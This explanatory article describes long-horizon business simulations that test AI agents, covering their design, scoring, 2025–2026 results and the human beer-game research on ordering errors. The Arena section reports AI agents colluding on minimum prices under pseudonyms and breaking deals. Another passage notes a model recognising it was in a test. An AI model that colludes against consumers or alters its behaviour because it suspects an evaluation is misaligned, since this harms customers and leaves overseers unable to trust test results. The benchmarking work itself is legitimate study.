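# Long-horizon business simulations as tests of AI agents

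## What is a long-horizon business simulation meant to measure?

A long-horizon business simulation is a computer model of a small company, usually a shop, that an AI agent runs for months or a year of simulated time. The agent buys stock, sets prices and pays the bills, and its score is normally the money it has at the end. *Vending-Bench* (Backlund and Petersson, 2025) started the genre with a single vending machine, and other groups have since built similar simulations of supermarkets, online stores and a startup.

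A day in Backlund and Petersson's simulation might go like this. In the morning the agent gets a message listing the previous day's sales and any new e-mail. It reads a wholesaler's reply, checks its bank balance and storeroom, and finds that cola is running low. It writes back to order 60 cans, giving a delivery address and account number. It tells a helper program, which stands in for an on-site worker, to refill the machine and raise the price of a chocolate bar. Then it writes itself a note about the order and ends the day. The simulator works out the day's sales from the prices, the weather and the day of the week.

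None of this is difficult. The question is whether an agent can keep doing it sensibly for a few hundred days in a row.

### The agent and its memory

In this research, an agent is a language model running in a loop. The model can act on the simulated shop only through tool calls, which are requests in a fixed format that name an action and its details, such as ordering a certain quantity of a product. The simulator carries out each request and returns the result as text, which the model reads before writing its next request. In *AutoVend*, Shi, Li and colleagues (2026) give their agent 18 tools for running 20 vending machines from one warehouse. Their instructions warn the agent that no human will approve its plans or point out its mistakes. A run is one complete play of the simulation, from the first day to the last or to bankruptcy.

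A run produces far more text than fits in the model's context window, which is the amount of text it can take into account at one time. *YC-Bench* (He, Jain and colleagues, 2026) keeps only the last 20 turns of the conversation. *E-Commerce Bench* (Fan, Shen and colleagues, 2026) lets the record grow to 120,000 tokens (a token is a word or part of a word), then deletes the oldest exchanges until it has freed 60,000. To keep information longer, the agent must write it in notes that the simulator stores outside the window. E-Commerce Bench allows 20 notes. An agent that doesn't write down which supplier cheated it may well buy from that supplier again. But agents can often look facts up again. YC-Bench, for example, has a tool that lists past successes and failures for each client, so an agent that keeps poor notes can still do well if it checks.

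What a simulation measures also depends on how it handles time. In *RetailBench* (Zhang, Wang and colleagues, 2026), a supermarket's day ends only when the agent asks for it to end, so the agent can study its records before acting. In Fan and colleagues' simulation, nearly every tool uses up simulated minutes from a ten-hour day. Sending a message takes 30 minutes whether it goes to one supplier or ten, so an agent that writes to its suppliers one by one can spend the whole day on messages.

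### Goods on the shelf and goods on the way

Most of these businesses depend on ordering stock. Suppose a kiosk sells ten bottles of water a day. Its supplier takes three days to deliver, as in AutoVend, and this delay is called the lead time. On Monday morning the kiosk has 24 bottles on the shelf, and another 30, ordered on Sunday, will arrive on Wednesday morning. Those 30 bottles are the supply line, meaning goods ordered but not yet received. The inventory position is shelf stock plus the supply line, minus anything the kiosk still owes customers. Here it is 54 bottles.

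Suppose the owner always wants four days' sales, 40 bottles, on the shelf or on the way. An agent that uses the inventory position, which counts both, orders nothing on Monday, when the position is 54, or on Tuesday, when it is 44. On Wednesday the position is 34, so the agent orders six bottles. An agent that counts only the shelf finds 24 bottles on Monday and orders 16, then finds 14 on Tuesday and orders 26. On Wednesday, after the delivery, it finds 34 and orders six. It has ordered 48 bottles instead of six, and by Friday morning the kiosk holds 56.

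Extra stock has a holding cost. In the simulation by Shi, Li and colleagues, warehouse rent is charged on every unit every day, and goods expire after 30 or 90 days. Too little stock also loses money. If Sunday's order arrives a day late, the kiosk starts Wednesday with four bottles for ten customers and runs out. In AutoVend, the shop loses those sales. In the beer game, a classroom exercise from the 1960s about a four-stage supply chain, a supplier that runs out still owes the goods and pays a penalty until it delivers them. *Reliability and Effectiveness of Autonomous AI Agents in Supply Chain Management* (Long, Simchi-Levi and colleagues, 2026) puts an AI agent in charge of each stage, and the agent's only decision is how much to order each week.

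The arithmetic in the kiosk is trivial, but the agent has to remember on Monday that it placed an order on Sunday, and it has to make a habit of using what it remembers.

### Why make the test long and easy?

Backlund and Petersson began by asking why language models did very well in exams and programming contests by early 2025, yet the "digital co-workers" one might have expected had not appeared. They cite speculation by John Schulman, a co-founder of OpenAI, that the missing ability was long-term coherence.

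That is a slightly generous reading of what Schulman said. In the interview they cite, *John Schulman (OpenAI Cofounder)* from May 2024, the idea comes from the interviewer, Patel. He suggests that models are already smart from one word to the next, but are held back because five minutes later they are no longer working coherently towards the larger goal. Schulman partly agrees. He says some improvement on long tasks "might go quite far", but models also have "various weaknesses besides long-term coherence", such as trouble thinking hard or attending to what the user asked. He did not expect a little more coherence to be enough for human-level AI.

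METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models, found that models gain much less than people do from extra time on a task. But METR's tasks were difficult pieces of AI research, and an agent that fails at those may have lost track of what it was doing or may not know how to do the work. Backlund and Petersson therefore designed a long task made of easy steps. If the agent can write an order, read a delivery notice and set a price, but the business still collapses, lack of knowledge is probably not the reason.

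Length alone makes a task hard, because each step is another chance to fail. In *The Illusion of Diminishing Returns*, Sinha, Arun and colleagues (2025) consider a model that gets each step right with probability *p*, independently of the others, and never corrects an error. Its chance of completing *t* steps without a mistake is *p* to the power *t*, so it can manage about ln(*s*)/ln(*p*) steps with success rate *s*. At 99% accuracy per step, the chance of making no mistakes falls to one half after 69 steps. At 99.9%, this takes 693 steps. The feasible task becomes ten times as long, even though the difference in accuracy would barely show up in a short test.

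Sinha and colleagues also tested the argument with a simple task. They gave models a list of common five-letter words, each paired with a number, and then one word per turn. The model had to look up the word's number and add it to a running total. Because the models had both the knowledge and the plan, the task tested only execution, meaning how well they carried out the plan. Nearly all the models got the first step right almost every time. When they answered without reasoning first, even the best model completed 15 turns without an error in less than half of its attempts. Models that reasoned before answering could handle far more steps in a single turn.

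Running a shop differs from keeping a running total, however. The agent can repair most mistakes. A badly priced chocolate bar, for example, costs a few dollars and takes one tool call to fix. Other mistakes do more harm than one failed step, because cash spent on the wrong stock in March is not available in April. The agent also has to make its own plan, which means finding out what sells, at what price, and whom to buy it from. Each step may be easy to carry out, but deciding what to do is less easy.

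Later designs are deliberately harder. *Vending-Bench 2*, from Backlund and Petersson's company Andon Labs, has suppliers who overcharge or try bait-and-switch tactics, deliveries that arrive late and customers who demand refunds. The company describes the test as measuring whether models can "stay coherent and successfully manage a simulated business". An agent could be coherent and still manage the business badly, for example by keeping perfect records and never running out of cola while paying double for it all year.

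Backlund and Petersson also meant their simulation to measure how well AI can acquire money. They point out that acquiring money is a step in many scenarios in which AI becomes dangerous, so the ability is worth monitoring.

### What counts as coherence, and what counts as long

In the plainest account of coherence, from He and colleagues, an agent stays aligned with its goal over hundreds or thousands of steps, retains crucial facts from its past, and does not collapse into repetition or made-up facts. Shi, Tao and colleagues (2026) add in *MerchantBench* that the agent must adapt its decisions as evidence builds up. An agent that places the same order every Monday whatever happens is consistent, but its actions soon stop fitting the evidence available to it. Coherence therefore means that an agent's beliefs, plans and actions fit each other and the goal throughout a run, which sometimes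 requires changing the plan.

To test long-horizon behaviour, a simulation needs more than a large number of days. Shi, Tao and colleagues ask for an environment where actions limit later choices, feedback arrives after different delays, and incoherent behaviour does measurable damage that adds up. They also want demand to shift, because in an unchanging market an agent could find one good routine and repeat it. A paper by He and colleagues makes a related complaint about the first Vending-Bench, where sales drop the day after the agent sets a wrong price, so the feedback is almost immediate. In their own simulated startup, about a third of the clients secretly increase the amount of work after the agent has accepted a contract, and the agent can identify them only from a pattern of missed deadlines.

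These tests also give agents a different kind of task from most others. Fan and colleagues distinguish episodic tasks from continuing ones, using terms from reinforcement learning, the branch of AI in which programs learn from rewards. An episodic task ends when the agent reaches a goal, such as repairing a program so that it passes its checks. A continuing task has no such end. The business simulations resemble continuing tasks because no success ends them early, although they do stop on day 180 or day 365. Shi, Li and colleagues point out that costs accrue and the world changes whether or not the agent acts. An agent can therefore fail by stopping work, which is seldom true when a task ends at its goal. In AutoVend, fixed fees of 80 yuan a day would reduce an idle agent's opening 40,000 yuan to 25,600 by the end. In RetailBench, where the opening budget is 30,000 and the rent is 600 a day,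 an idle agent would run out of money in 50 days.

### Four things in one number

Suppose one agent finishes the year with $6,000 and another with $4,000. The first may have more business skill and have haggled better. It may have been more coherent, keeping track of its deliveries while the second kept reordering goods already on the way. The $6,000 may also be one good run from an agent that goes bankrupt every other time. That agent would be unreliable, since reliability depends on how little an agent's results vary when it repeats the same task and how bad its worst runs are. Or the first agent may have been lucky to get a hot summer and an honest wholesaler.

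Repeated runs address the reliability problem, but studies differ in how many they use. Long and colleagues run each set-up of the beer game 30 times. Andon Labs and Fan and colleagues average the results of five runs per model, while AutoVend, YC-Bench and MerchantBench use three runs per model or set-up. Zhang and colleagues report only each model's best completed run, so their main comparison shows how well an agent can perform but not how often it performs that well.

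A designer can reduce the role of luck by making the simulated world follow fixed rules. In the first Vending-Bench, a language model writes the suppliers' replies, so two agents that behave identically can get different offers. Fan and colleagues instead use fixed rules to decide every price and concession, and use a language model only to put the decisions into words. Their customers also follow a fixed demand model. Almost all the variation between runs then comes from the agent, since a language model can choose differently when it faces the same situation twice. The drawback is that every agent is tested in the same world, which may happen to suit one agent's habits. Shi, Li and colleagues, who also use a single frozen world, accept that their findings need testing under other conditions.

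Skill and coherence are much harder to separate. Besides money, E-Commerce Bench reports six measures, including negotiation, fraud avoidance and learning over the year, but none of coherence itself. MerchantBench comes closer with a measure of sustained activity. For every 30-day stretch of a run, it calculates the share of scheduled decision times at which the agent used at least one tool, then reports the lowest share. This measure detects an agent that has stopped acting, but not one that acts every day and makes foolish decisions.

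### The main simulations compared

| Simulation | Business | Simulated length | Main score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Vending-Bench 2 | One vending machine | One year | Final bank balance |
| RetailBench | One supermarket | 180 days, in a simulator built for about 1,000 | Final net worth and days survived |
| MerchantBench | One online store that holds no stock | 365 days | Final net assets |
| E-Commerce Bench | Up to four online stores | 365 days | Total assets at year end |
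| YC-Bench | A startup doing contract work | One year | Final company funds |
| AutoVend | 20 vending machines and a warehouse | 180 days | Final net assets |
| Beer game, Long and colleagues | Four-stage supply chain, one agent per stage | 25 weeks | Total cost of the chain (lower is better) |

Simulated length is a poor guide to the amount of work. A year of Vending-Bench 2 takes 3,000 to 6,000 messages, a year of YC-Bench takes roughly 500 steps by Fan and colleagues' count, and each agent in the beer game makes 25 decisions. The beer game also differs from the others in having no prices to set and no suppliers to negotiate with, which makes it the closest on the list to a pure test of whether an agent keeps track of what it has ordered.

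The scoring rules also favor different behavior at the end of a run. Vending-Bench 2 counts only money in the bank, so a sensible agent lets its stock run down in December. AutoVend counts unexpired stock at what it cost, including goods in transit, so a full warehouse on the last day lowers the score only by the rent.

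## How does an agent run a simulated vending machine, and how much does it earn?

In the first Vending-Bench, released in February 2025, the agent starts with $500 in the bank and nothing to sell. It pays $2 a day for the machine's site, so it could do nothing and still cover the fee for 250 days. The simulator ends the run only after ten days in a row without payment. To earn anything, the agent must stock the machine, which takes several small tasks done in the right order.

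### From an empty machine to the first sale

The agent first uses a search engine to find out what sells well in vending machines and which wholesalers are near its address. It then e-mails a few of them to ask what they stock. The wholesalers are real companies, but the simulator answers for them. In the set-up that Backlund and Petersson describe, the simulator replies the next simulated day, and only if the wholesaler's address is real. It looks the company up online, and GPT-4o, an OpenAI model, writes a realistic answer from the results.

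Once the agent has placed an order, the goods take a few days to reach its storeroom. The agent gets an e-mail when they arrive, and they must then be loaded into the machine, which has six slots for small items and six for large ones. The main agent can't do this itself, so it sends written instructions to the helper program, called a sub-agent, which also counts the remaining stock and collects the cash. The main agent can later ask the sub-agent what it did. Claude 3.5 Sonnet, an Anthropic model and the most successful in the 2025 tests, did this often. Other models generally gave instructions without following up.

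Each tool call moves the clock forward by 5 minutes, 25 minutes, 75 minutes or five hours, depending on the tool, and the agent can also skip to the next morning. It sees only the last 30,000 tokens of its history, so it has three places to keep notes: a scratchpad for free text, a store of labelled facts (such as a supplier's account number) and a database it can search by meaning instead of exact words. None has a stated size limit.

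Sonnet wrote a long summary in its notebook every day, sometimes noting whether the day had been good or bad, but never reread any of it. Backlund and Petersson suggest that the writing may have helped anyway, much as working through a problem on paper does.

A run ended when the agent went bankrupt or after 2,000 messages. Because the limit was on messages, an agent that did a lot each day got through fewer days than one that kept skipping to the next morning. The longest-lasting model, OpenAI's o3-mini, reached day 222. Most runs used about 25 million tokens and took five to ten hours of real time.

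Backlund and Petersson also varied the starting conditions for GPT-4o mini, a smaller model. With $100 instead of $500, it sold far fewer items because it had less time to make a purchase before the fee used up its money. Starting with $2,500 raised sales slightly, but the runs varied too much for a clear conclusion. With a $5 fee, every run ended before day 100. Surprisingly, abolishing the fee didn't raise sales at all, and the agent seemed to get stuck in loops of waiting for the next day. Five runs per setting with a weak model are limited evidence, but they suggest that a shortage of cash was not the main thing limiting this agent.

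### How the simulator decides what customers buy

There are no individual customers in the simulation. Once a day, the simulator calculates the sales of each product in five steps:

1. GPT-4o makes up three numbers for the product, which the simulator then stores: a reference price, the base sales per day at that price, and the price elasticity, which is how strongly sales respond to a change in price.
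2. The simulator works out how far the agent's price is from the reference price, as a percentage. It combines this with the elasticity to get a factor, and multiplies base sales by it.
3. It multiplies the result again for the day of the week, the month and the weather. A sunny weekend in June sells more than a rainy Monday in February.
4. It adjusts for variety. A good range of products helps sales, while too many options can cut them by up to half.
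5. It adds random noise and rounds to a whole number, which can't be below zero or above the stock in the machine.

The second step is the one an agent can do most about. Read in the simplest way, it is a straight line:

sales = base sales × (1 + elasticity × (price − reference price) / reference price)

In an invented example, the agent buys bottles of iced tea for $1.00 each. The tea has a reference price of $2.00, base sales of 10 bottles a day and an elasticity of −1.5. At $2.00, the agent makes a gross profit of $10.00 a day. If it charges $2.50, which is 25% above the reference price, sales fall by 1.5 times 25%, or 37.5%, to 6.25 bottles a day. Each bottle then earns $1.50, so the daily gross profit is about $9.38, roughly 62 cents less than at $2.00, before any effect of weekday or weather.

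Cutting the price to $1.50 is worse, because the agent sells 13.75 bottles a day but makes only $6.88 in profit. The most profitable price on this demand line is about $2.17, which earns $10.21 a day, 21 cents more than the reference price.

The agent can gain more by getting a lower price from its supplier. If it buys the same bottle for 60 cents and still charges $2.00, it makes $14.00 a day. That is $4.00 more, about nineteen times what it gained by finding the perfect price. The numbers are invented, but for any product already priced near the right level, small pricing errors reduce profit only slightly, while each cent off the purchase price adds a cent of profit on every unit sold.

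Backlund and Petersson describe the second step in words, so the straight line is only one possible reading. If demand followed a curve with the same elasticity at every price, the agent would sell about 7.2 bottles at $2.50 and make $10.73, so the higher price would earn more. An agent in the simulation can't see the formula or the three numbers it uses. It sees yesterday's sales, which also reflect the weekday, the weather and random noise, and it would have to hold a price steady for a while to learn much from them.

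Some agents did learn from their sales. In its best run, Sonnet recorded that it was selling six or seven cans of Red Bull on an average day and eight to ten at weekends, an effect that the third step adds. GPT-4o mini sold an average of 473 items per run, against 375 for Google's Gemini 1.5 Pro, but finished with a slightly lower net worth because it charged too little.

### What the second version changed

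Andon Labs replaced the simulation with Vending-Bench 2 in November 2025. The starting balance and the fee stayed the same, but a run now lasts a year unless the agent goes more than ten days in a row without paying it. The fee comes to $730 over the year, so an agent has to earn at least $230 to pay all of it.

The change in scoring matters because the first version measured net worth, which included cash still in the machine and unsold goods at their wholesale price. An agent could therefore buy far too much stock with almost no loss to its score. This happened in the most successful run of 2025, where Sonnet kept ordering new products when it could have refilled the machine from its own storeroom. Only one of the ten runs by Sonnet and o3-mini ended with more than $500 in cash, and it wasn't this one, so the most successful run would not have made a profit if scored on cash alone.

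The second version scores the agent only on its bank balance. Andon Labs tells the agent this in its initial instructions, which also give it a name (Charles Paxton), an employer (Vendings and Stuff) and an outdoor machine in San Francisco. Card payments reach the account within a day, but the agent has to collect cash from the machine, so any cash left there on the last day presumably doesn't count.

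The suppliers are also harder to deal with. Some cheat, and even the honest ones try to get as much money as they can from the agent. A supplier that has been reliable for months can go out of business, so the agent needs a backup. Andon Labs based these problems, along with the late deliveries and refund demands, on its experience with real vending machines. To help agents cope, it added better tools for taking notes and setting reminders.

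Hostile suppliers should matter a great deal, given the arithmetic of the iced tea, and the examples support this. *Vending-Bench 2 Tests AI Long-Term Business Coherence*, a language model's summary of an earlier version of Andon Labs' page, contrasts two agents. Gemini 3 Pro asked to pay 50 to 60 cents when a supplier quoted $1.50 for a can of soda. GPT-5.1 paid $2.40 a can, which left it between 10 and 60 cents on each can it sold. According to Andon Labs, the best agents tend to get good prices by haggling persistently or finding better suppliers, and they keep using their tools at a steady rate all year.

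According to the same summary, the agent can see about 69,000 tokens of its history, a little over twice as much as before, and pays $100 for every million tokens it writes. That charge is hard to reconcile with Andon Labs' own figure of 60 to 100 million output tokens per run, which would cost the agent $6,000 to $10,000. Spread over 3,000 to 6,000 messages, that many tokens would also mean at least 10,000 per message. The figure probably includes text the model reads as well as text it writes.

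Every model gets the same instructions and tools. In Latent Space's *Reality*, a 2026 podcast interview, Backlund and Petersson say they kept the surrounding software simple to avoid favouring any model. They admit they may have done so anyway, since a model can happen to suit a particular set-up. They like the idea of letting each model write its own instructions, but in their experience models are still bad at judging what tools they need. Models tend to build an elaborate inventory system at the start instead of improving a simple one as they go.

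### Rivals at the same location

Testing business skill with a lone agent is strange because the agent has no competitors. Vending-Bench Arena keeps the rules of the second version but puts several agents at the same location, each with its own machine. They can undercut each other, make deals, or trade. Each agent's score is still its own bank balance, so helping a rival improves an agent's score only if it gets something in return.

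Vending Times' *AI models collude, break deals in simulated vending competition* (2026) describes a contest among Claude Opus 5, GPT-5.6 Sol and the Chinese model Kimi K3, set on a busy San Francisco street. The agents could e-mail one another under pseudonyms and soon began discussing minimum prices.

In Andon Labs' later *Opus 5.5, GPT-6 Sol and Grok 4.7 on Vending-Bench* (2026), three new models each ran a machine alone and then competed in four Arena games, where all three earned less. GPT-6 Sol won three of the four games. Its average balance fell 27%, from $14,428 alone to $10,530 in the Arena. Grok 4.7's fell 25%, from $10,537 to $7,930, and Claude Opus 5.5's fell 12%, from $9,235 to $8,094. Grok was $1,300 ahead of Opus when running alone but finished slightly behind it in the Arena, which may well be chance with only four games.

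The three agents in the Arena ended with about $26,500 combined, far more than any of them made alone. So the rivals don't simply split one machine's sales, and an agent can do reasonably well without beating the others.

### Earnings in 2025

The first results were modest compared with later ones. Claude 3.5 Sonnet finished with an average net worth of $2,218 across five runs, while o3-mini averaged $907. Four of the nine models, including GPT-4o at $335, averaged less than the $500 they started with.

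These averages don't show that, under the early scoring, an agent that broke down early and used up its messages within a few simulated weeks could finish with more money than one that kept trading badly. Sonnet's worst run sold nothing but still finished with $476, because the agent gave up after losing only $24 in fees. GPT-4o sold at least 108 items in every run and did worse.

For that reason, and because the scores measure different things, comparing Sonnet's $2,218 with a 2026 result is a poor way to measure how much agents have improved. However, Backlund says in the Latent Space interview that models in the original test "crashed out earlier" but now survive the full year all the time. Grok 4.3 barely survived, finishing its year with an average of $35.

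### The standings in 2026

In mid-November 2026, Google's Gemini 4 Carbon ranked first with $16,484 and OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra second with $15,515, according to *AI开售货机一年 Claude猜考场排第12* (2026), a short report by the Chinese technology outlet 新智元. Andon Labs' own table from September has GPT-6 Astra first with the same score. The table below combines these two sources with the September test of three new models. It leaves out some models from the November standings, where Claude Fable 5.2 was twelfth.

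| Model | Average final balance | Source |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini 4 Carbon | $16,484 | 新智元, November |
| GPT-6 Astra | $15,515 ± $1,074 | Andon Labs, September |
| GPT-6 Sol | $14,428 | Andon Labs, September |
| Claude Opus 5 | $11,182 ± $2,094 | Andon Labs, September |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | $10,937 ± $1,181 | Andon Labs, September |
| Grok 4.7 | $10,537 | Andon Labs, September |
| Claude Fable 5.2 | $9,628 | 新智元, November |
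| GPT-5.6 Sol | $9,619 ± $1,338 | Andon Labs, September |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | $9,235 | Andon Labs, September |

The three models in the September test had six runs each, compared with the leaderboard's usual five. With so few runs, chance can decide the order of models with similar scores. Opus 5 is $245 ahead of Opus 4.7, but the margins of error on their scores are several times that. Luck is much less likely to explain the gap of more than $4,300 between GPT-6 Astra and Opus 5.

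All these scores come from one company, Andon Labs. Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks AI progress, also lists results for Vending-Bench 2, but it takes them from Andon Labs' public leaderboard. Anthropic was one of Andon Labs' early customers, so a sceptical reader might worry about favouritism, but the November standings show no sign of it.

Fable 5.2 recognised that it was in a test and remembered from the 2025 paper that the demand model gives every product an elasticity, a reference price and base sales. It still came only twelfth, since knowing that these parameters exist doesn't reveal their values, and according to 新智元 it had a larger problem with buying. The agent placed small orders that didn't qualify for wholesale prices, negotiated weakly and paid 40% more than necessary for the same goods. For the invented iced tea, paying $1.40 instead of $1.00 would cut the daily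 profit at the reference price from $10 to $6.

### Is each new model better than the last?

Andon Labs fits a straight line through the scores of models that set a new record when they came out. As of September 2026, the line rose by $822 a month and accounted for 95% of the variation among those scores (R² = 0.95). A separate line for Chinese models was about 111 days behind but rose faster, by $1,047 a month. If both trends continue, the lines will cross in October 2027.

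The line would fit the records fairly closely even if progress were uneven, because records can only go up. Progress has been uneven. GPT-6 Astra beat the previous record by more than the trend rises in five months, and Gemini 4 Carbon then raised the record by less than $1,000.

The forecast is also unstable. When the summary of the earlier page appeared, Claude Opus 4.6 was among the leaders, the main line was rising by $693 a month, and the lines were projected to cross in February 2027. Adding a few new models moved the projected date by eight months.

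A company's newest model does not always earn the most. Opus 5.5 made about $1,900 less than Opus 5. Earlier in the year, Petersson told an audience of engineers that Opus 4.8 had done "much, much worse" than Opus 4.7, and that his team at first suspected a fault in the test. He later attributed the drop to a change in training. By his account, Anthropic wrote in its documentation that it had dropped a part of the training meant to teach business skills. Nobody has tested that explanation in isolation. If he is right, a model's score depends partly on whether its maker trained it for business, and a lower score need not mean that a newer model is less capable in general.

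These earnings are still far below the roughly $63,000 a year that Andon Labs thinks a strong human strategy could earn. The score has no fixed ceiling, so the test can keep distinguishing between models for some time. Backlund and Petersson consider this one of the main advantages of scoring in dollars.

### What a run costs

In September 2026, running a model through one simulated year cost about $104 in real money for GPT-6 Sol, $476 for Opus 5.5 and $810 for GPT-6 Astra. GPT-6 Sol reached 93% of Astra's score for about an eighth of the price.

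If the business had to pay for the model that runs it, Astra would have about $14,705 left and Sol $14,324. That would shrink Astra's lead from nearly $1,100 to about $380, which is well within the margin of error on Astra's score, so the two are about equal choices for running a vending machine.

Andon Labs calculates the costs on its leaderboard from each provider's prices for input and output tokens, ignoring caching discounts. Providers give these discounts when a request begins with text they have already processed, as an agent's requests mostly do because each one repeats the conversation so far. The first Vending-Bench could not benefit from caching because the agent's 30,000-token window slid forward with every message, so each request began at a different point in the conversation. Andon Labs added caching in the second version, so its actual costs are probably lower than the published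 ones.

Six runs of GPT-6 Astra cost $4,860 at the published price, compared with $624 for six runs of GPT-6 Sol. Costs like these help explain why nobody runs each of the more than 60 models on the leaderboard a hundred times.

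## What mistakes do people make in supply-chain games?

Researchers spent decades studying how people run simulated businesses before anyone gave the job to a language model. Much of that work uses the beer game, which Long and colleagues later gave to AI agents. Its players, like every vending-machine agent, must order the right amount of stock when deliveries are delayed. People are bad at this, even when they have all the information they need.

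### How the beer game works

Four players form a chain. The retailer sells beer to customers and buys it from the wholesaler, who buys from the distributor, who buys from the factory. In the classroom version, pennies on a board represent cases of beer, and each card in a deck shows one week's customer demand.

Every week, each player receives a delivery, looks at the new order from the next player down the chain, and ships as much of it as the stock allows. Then each player orders from the next player up. The factory has nobody above it, so it decides how much to brew.

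An order takes two weeks to reach the supplier, and the beer takes another two weeks to arrive, so the lead time is four weeks. The factory's lead time is three weeks. If a supplier has run out, the beer arrives even later, and nobody warns the waiting player.

A case in stock costs 50 cents a week, and a case owed to a customer costs $1 a week. The team's four players try to keep their combined cost as low as possible, but they may not discuss their orders, and only the retailer sees what the customers buy.

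The game starts in balance, with 12 cases in each player's stock and four cases moving along every link each week. The only outside change comes in week 5, when customers start buying eight cases a week instead of four, which they do until the end.

### One small step, large waves

The game came out of industrial dynamics, which treats a company as a set of stocks and flows linked by delays. Jay Forrester of MIT founded the approach and published an account of it in 1958. Croson and Donohue (2006), in *Behavioral Causes of the Bullwhip Effect*, credit him with first pointing out that orders swing more widely the further one moves from the customer towards the factory. Researchers now call this the bullwhip effect.

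MIT had been teaching with the game for nearly thirty years when Sterman (1987) treated it as an experiment in *Modeling Managerial Behavior*. *Management Science* published his article in 1989. Over four years he collected the records of 48 games with 192 players, who ranged from undergraduates to senior executives of a computer company. Each player put $1 into a pot, which went to the team with the lowest costs. Players kept their accounts by hand, and so many made mistakes that Sterman could use only 11 games, with 44 players. The games he threw out tended to be slightly more extreme, so the published results make people look slightly better at the game than they were.

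The average team ran up costs of $2,028. Sterman also had a computer play all four roles using a simple ordering rule, with the settings that minimized total cost, and it ran up only $204. During play, the computer had no more information than the players did. But Sterman had tuned its settings to this particular demand pattern, which the players did not know in advance, so part of the tenfold gap is due to hindsight.

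Hindsight doesn't explain the shape of the results, though. These are averages over the 11 teams:

| Role | Highest weekly order (cases) | Variance of orders | Cost | Benchmark cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Customers | 8 | 1.6 | – | – |
| Retailer | 15 | 13 | $383 | $46 |
| Wholesaler | 19 | 23 | $635 | $50 |
| Distributor | 27 | 45 | $630 | $54 |
| Factory | 32 | 72 | $380 | $54 |

Customers raised their orders by four cases, while the factory raised its own by 28. The factory still had lower costs than the distributor, probably because its beer always took three weeks to produce and was never delayed by a supplier's shortage.

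The games followed much the same course. The retailer's stock ran down, then the wholesaler's, the distributor's and the factory's, and players ordered more as their stock fell. At the worst point, usually between weeks 20 and 25, players owed an average of 35 cases each. Then all the beer they had ordered arrived. Stocks peaked at about 40 cases a few weeks later, and orders collapsed. A full cycle lasted about 21 weeks, although customer demand had changed only once.

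After the game, Sterman asked the players to sketch what they thought customers had bought. Most drew a wave that rose to between 12 and 40 cases and then fell back to 12 or fewer. They blamed the customers for their own bad results, and some did not believe Sterman when he revealed the real demand. Blaming customers makes the original mistake, reordering beer that is already on its way, harder to correct. Players who do so will try to forecast demand better, but even a perfect forecast would not stop them from ordering the same beer again.

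### The beer that players don't count

To find out what the players were doing, Sterman fitted a rule to each person's orders:

order = max(0, expected demand + *a* × (*S′* − stock − *b* × supply line))

Stock means beer on hand minus any beer owed. The player starts with the amount the next customer will probably order, then adds to it if there is too little beer or subtracts from it if there is too much. *S′* is the target, and *a* is the share of the gap that the player tries to close in one week. The "max" stops orders from going below zero.

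The number *b* is the share of the supply line that the player counts. A player with *b* = 1 treats cases on the way the same as cases in the storeroom, while a player with *b* = 0 ignores them until they arrive.

On average, the rule explained 71% of the variation in a player's orders. The average *a* was 0.26 and the average *b* was 0.34, so a typical player counted about a third of the beer on the way. Only five players counted more than two-thirds of it. Costs are lowest when both *a* and *b* equal 1.

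Sterman compares this to a diner who orders another dinner each time the waiter passes because he is still hungry, and who has paid for a table full of dinners by the time the food comes.

For example, a shop sells 8 units a week and receives 8 each week. The lead time is four weeks, so 32 units are on the way. The owner wants 12 units in stock but has only 4, so the shop needs a one-time addition of 8 units. Each week, the owner tries to close half the gap (*a* = 0.5).

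The target depends on what the owner counts. With *b* = 1 it has to cover the 12 units of desired stock and the 32 on the way, so *S′* is 44. With *b* = 0 it covers only the stock, so *S′* is 12. Either way, the order in week 1 is the same:

- *b* = 1: 8 + 0.5 × (44 − 4 − 32) = 12
- *b* = 0: 8 + 0.5 × (12 − 4) = 12

In week 2 the stock is still 4, because the extra units are weeks away. The supply line has grown from 32 to 36, so an owner who counts it orders less, while one who looks only at the shelf sees the same shortage as before and orders 12 again.

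| Week | *b* = 1 | *b* = 0.34 (Sterman's average) | *b* = 0 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 12 | 12 | 12 |
| 2 | 10 | 11.3 | 12 |
| 3 | 9 | 10.8 | 12 |
| 4 | 8.5 | 10.3 | 12 |
| Extra units on the way | 7.5 | 12.4 | 16 |

With *b* = 1, the extra ordered approaches the shortfall of eight but never exceeds it. With *b* = 0, after four weeks the owner has ordered twice what the shop needs and doesn't know it yet.

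Suppose customers buy exactly eight units a week throughout. The owner orders at the start of each week, and units ordered in week 1 arrive during week 5. By week 11 the shop has 26 units in stock, more than double the target, and the owner has cut the weekly order to one unit. Four weeks later those small orders start to arrive. By week 18 the shop has no stock left and owes its customers six units.

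Two of Sterman's players came close to these extremes. The person running the factory for a team called Grizzly had an *a* of 0.65 and a *b* of 0. When the distributor's orders rose from 4 cases to 20, this player brewed 50 a week and ended up with 69 cases in stock and a distributor who now wanted about five. On the Suds team, the distributor's orders rose even higher, to 50 cases. But the factory player counted the whole supply line and raised production by less than the distributor had raised orders, so the swing in orders shrank at the factory.

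Most of the cost came from a bad habit rather than from inconsistency. When Sterman replaced the players with rules fitted to their own decisions and applied the same way every week, costs fell by only about 5%.

The players gave too little weight to the orders they had already placed. They hadn't forgotten them, because the record sheets in front of them listed every one. Sterman finds it hard to believe that managers in real companies forget what they have on order, but he expects the same trouble in markets such as commercial construction, where many competitors build at once and none of them can see how much the others have under way.

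Researchers have long used the rule to describe how people order. *How LLM Ordering Agents Respond to Imperfect Typhoon Warnings* (Joo, Cheon and Lee, 2026) still uses it, with Sterman's average values, as a human-like benchmark for AI agents.

### Sensible reasons for orders to swing

Swings in orders do not prove that anyone has made a mistake. In 1997 Lee, Padmanabhan and Whang set out four ways in which a perfectly rational company can end up with orders that vary more than its sales:

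- Forecasting. A shop that usually sells 100 units a week sells 110, and concludes that demand has risen. With a four-week lead time it now wants 40 more units on the way, so it orders 150. A 10% rise in sales has become a 50% rise in orders.
- Batching. A shop that orders once a month to save on delivery gives its supplier three weeks of silence and then one very large order.
- Price changes. Buyers stock up during a promotion and then buy little for a while.
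- Rationing. When goods are scarce and a supplier gives each buyer a fraction of what they asked for, buyers ask for more than they want.

Sterman's game rules out three of these. Prices are constant, a player can order any quantity every week at no extra charge, and nobody competes for the same supplier's beer. The game doesn't rule out forecasting, because the players didn't know what customers would do. A retailer who sees sales double has a decent reason to order extra for a while, and the wholesaler, who sees only the retailer's orders, has an even harder time judging demand.

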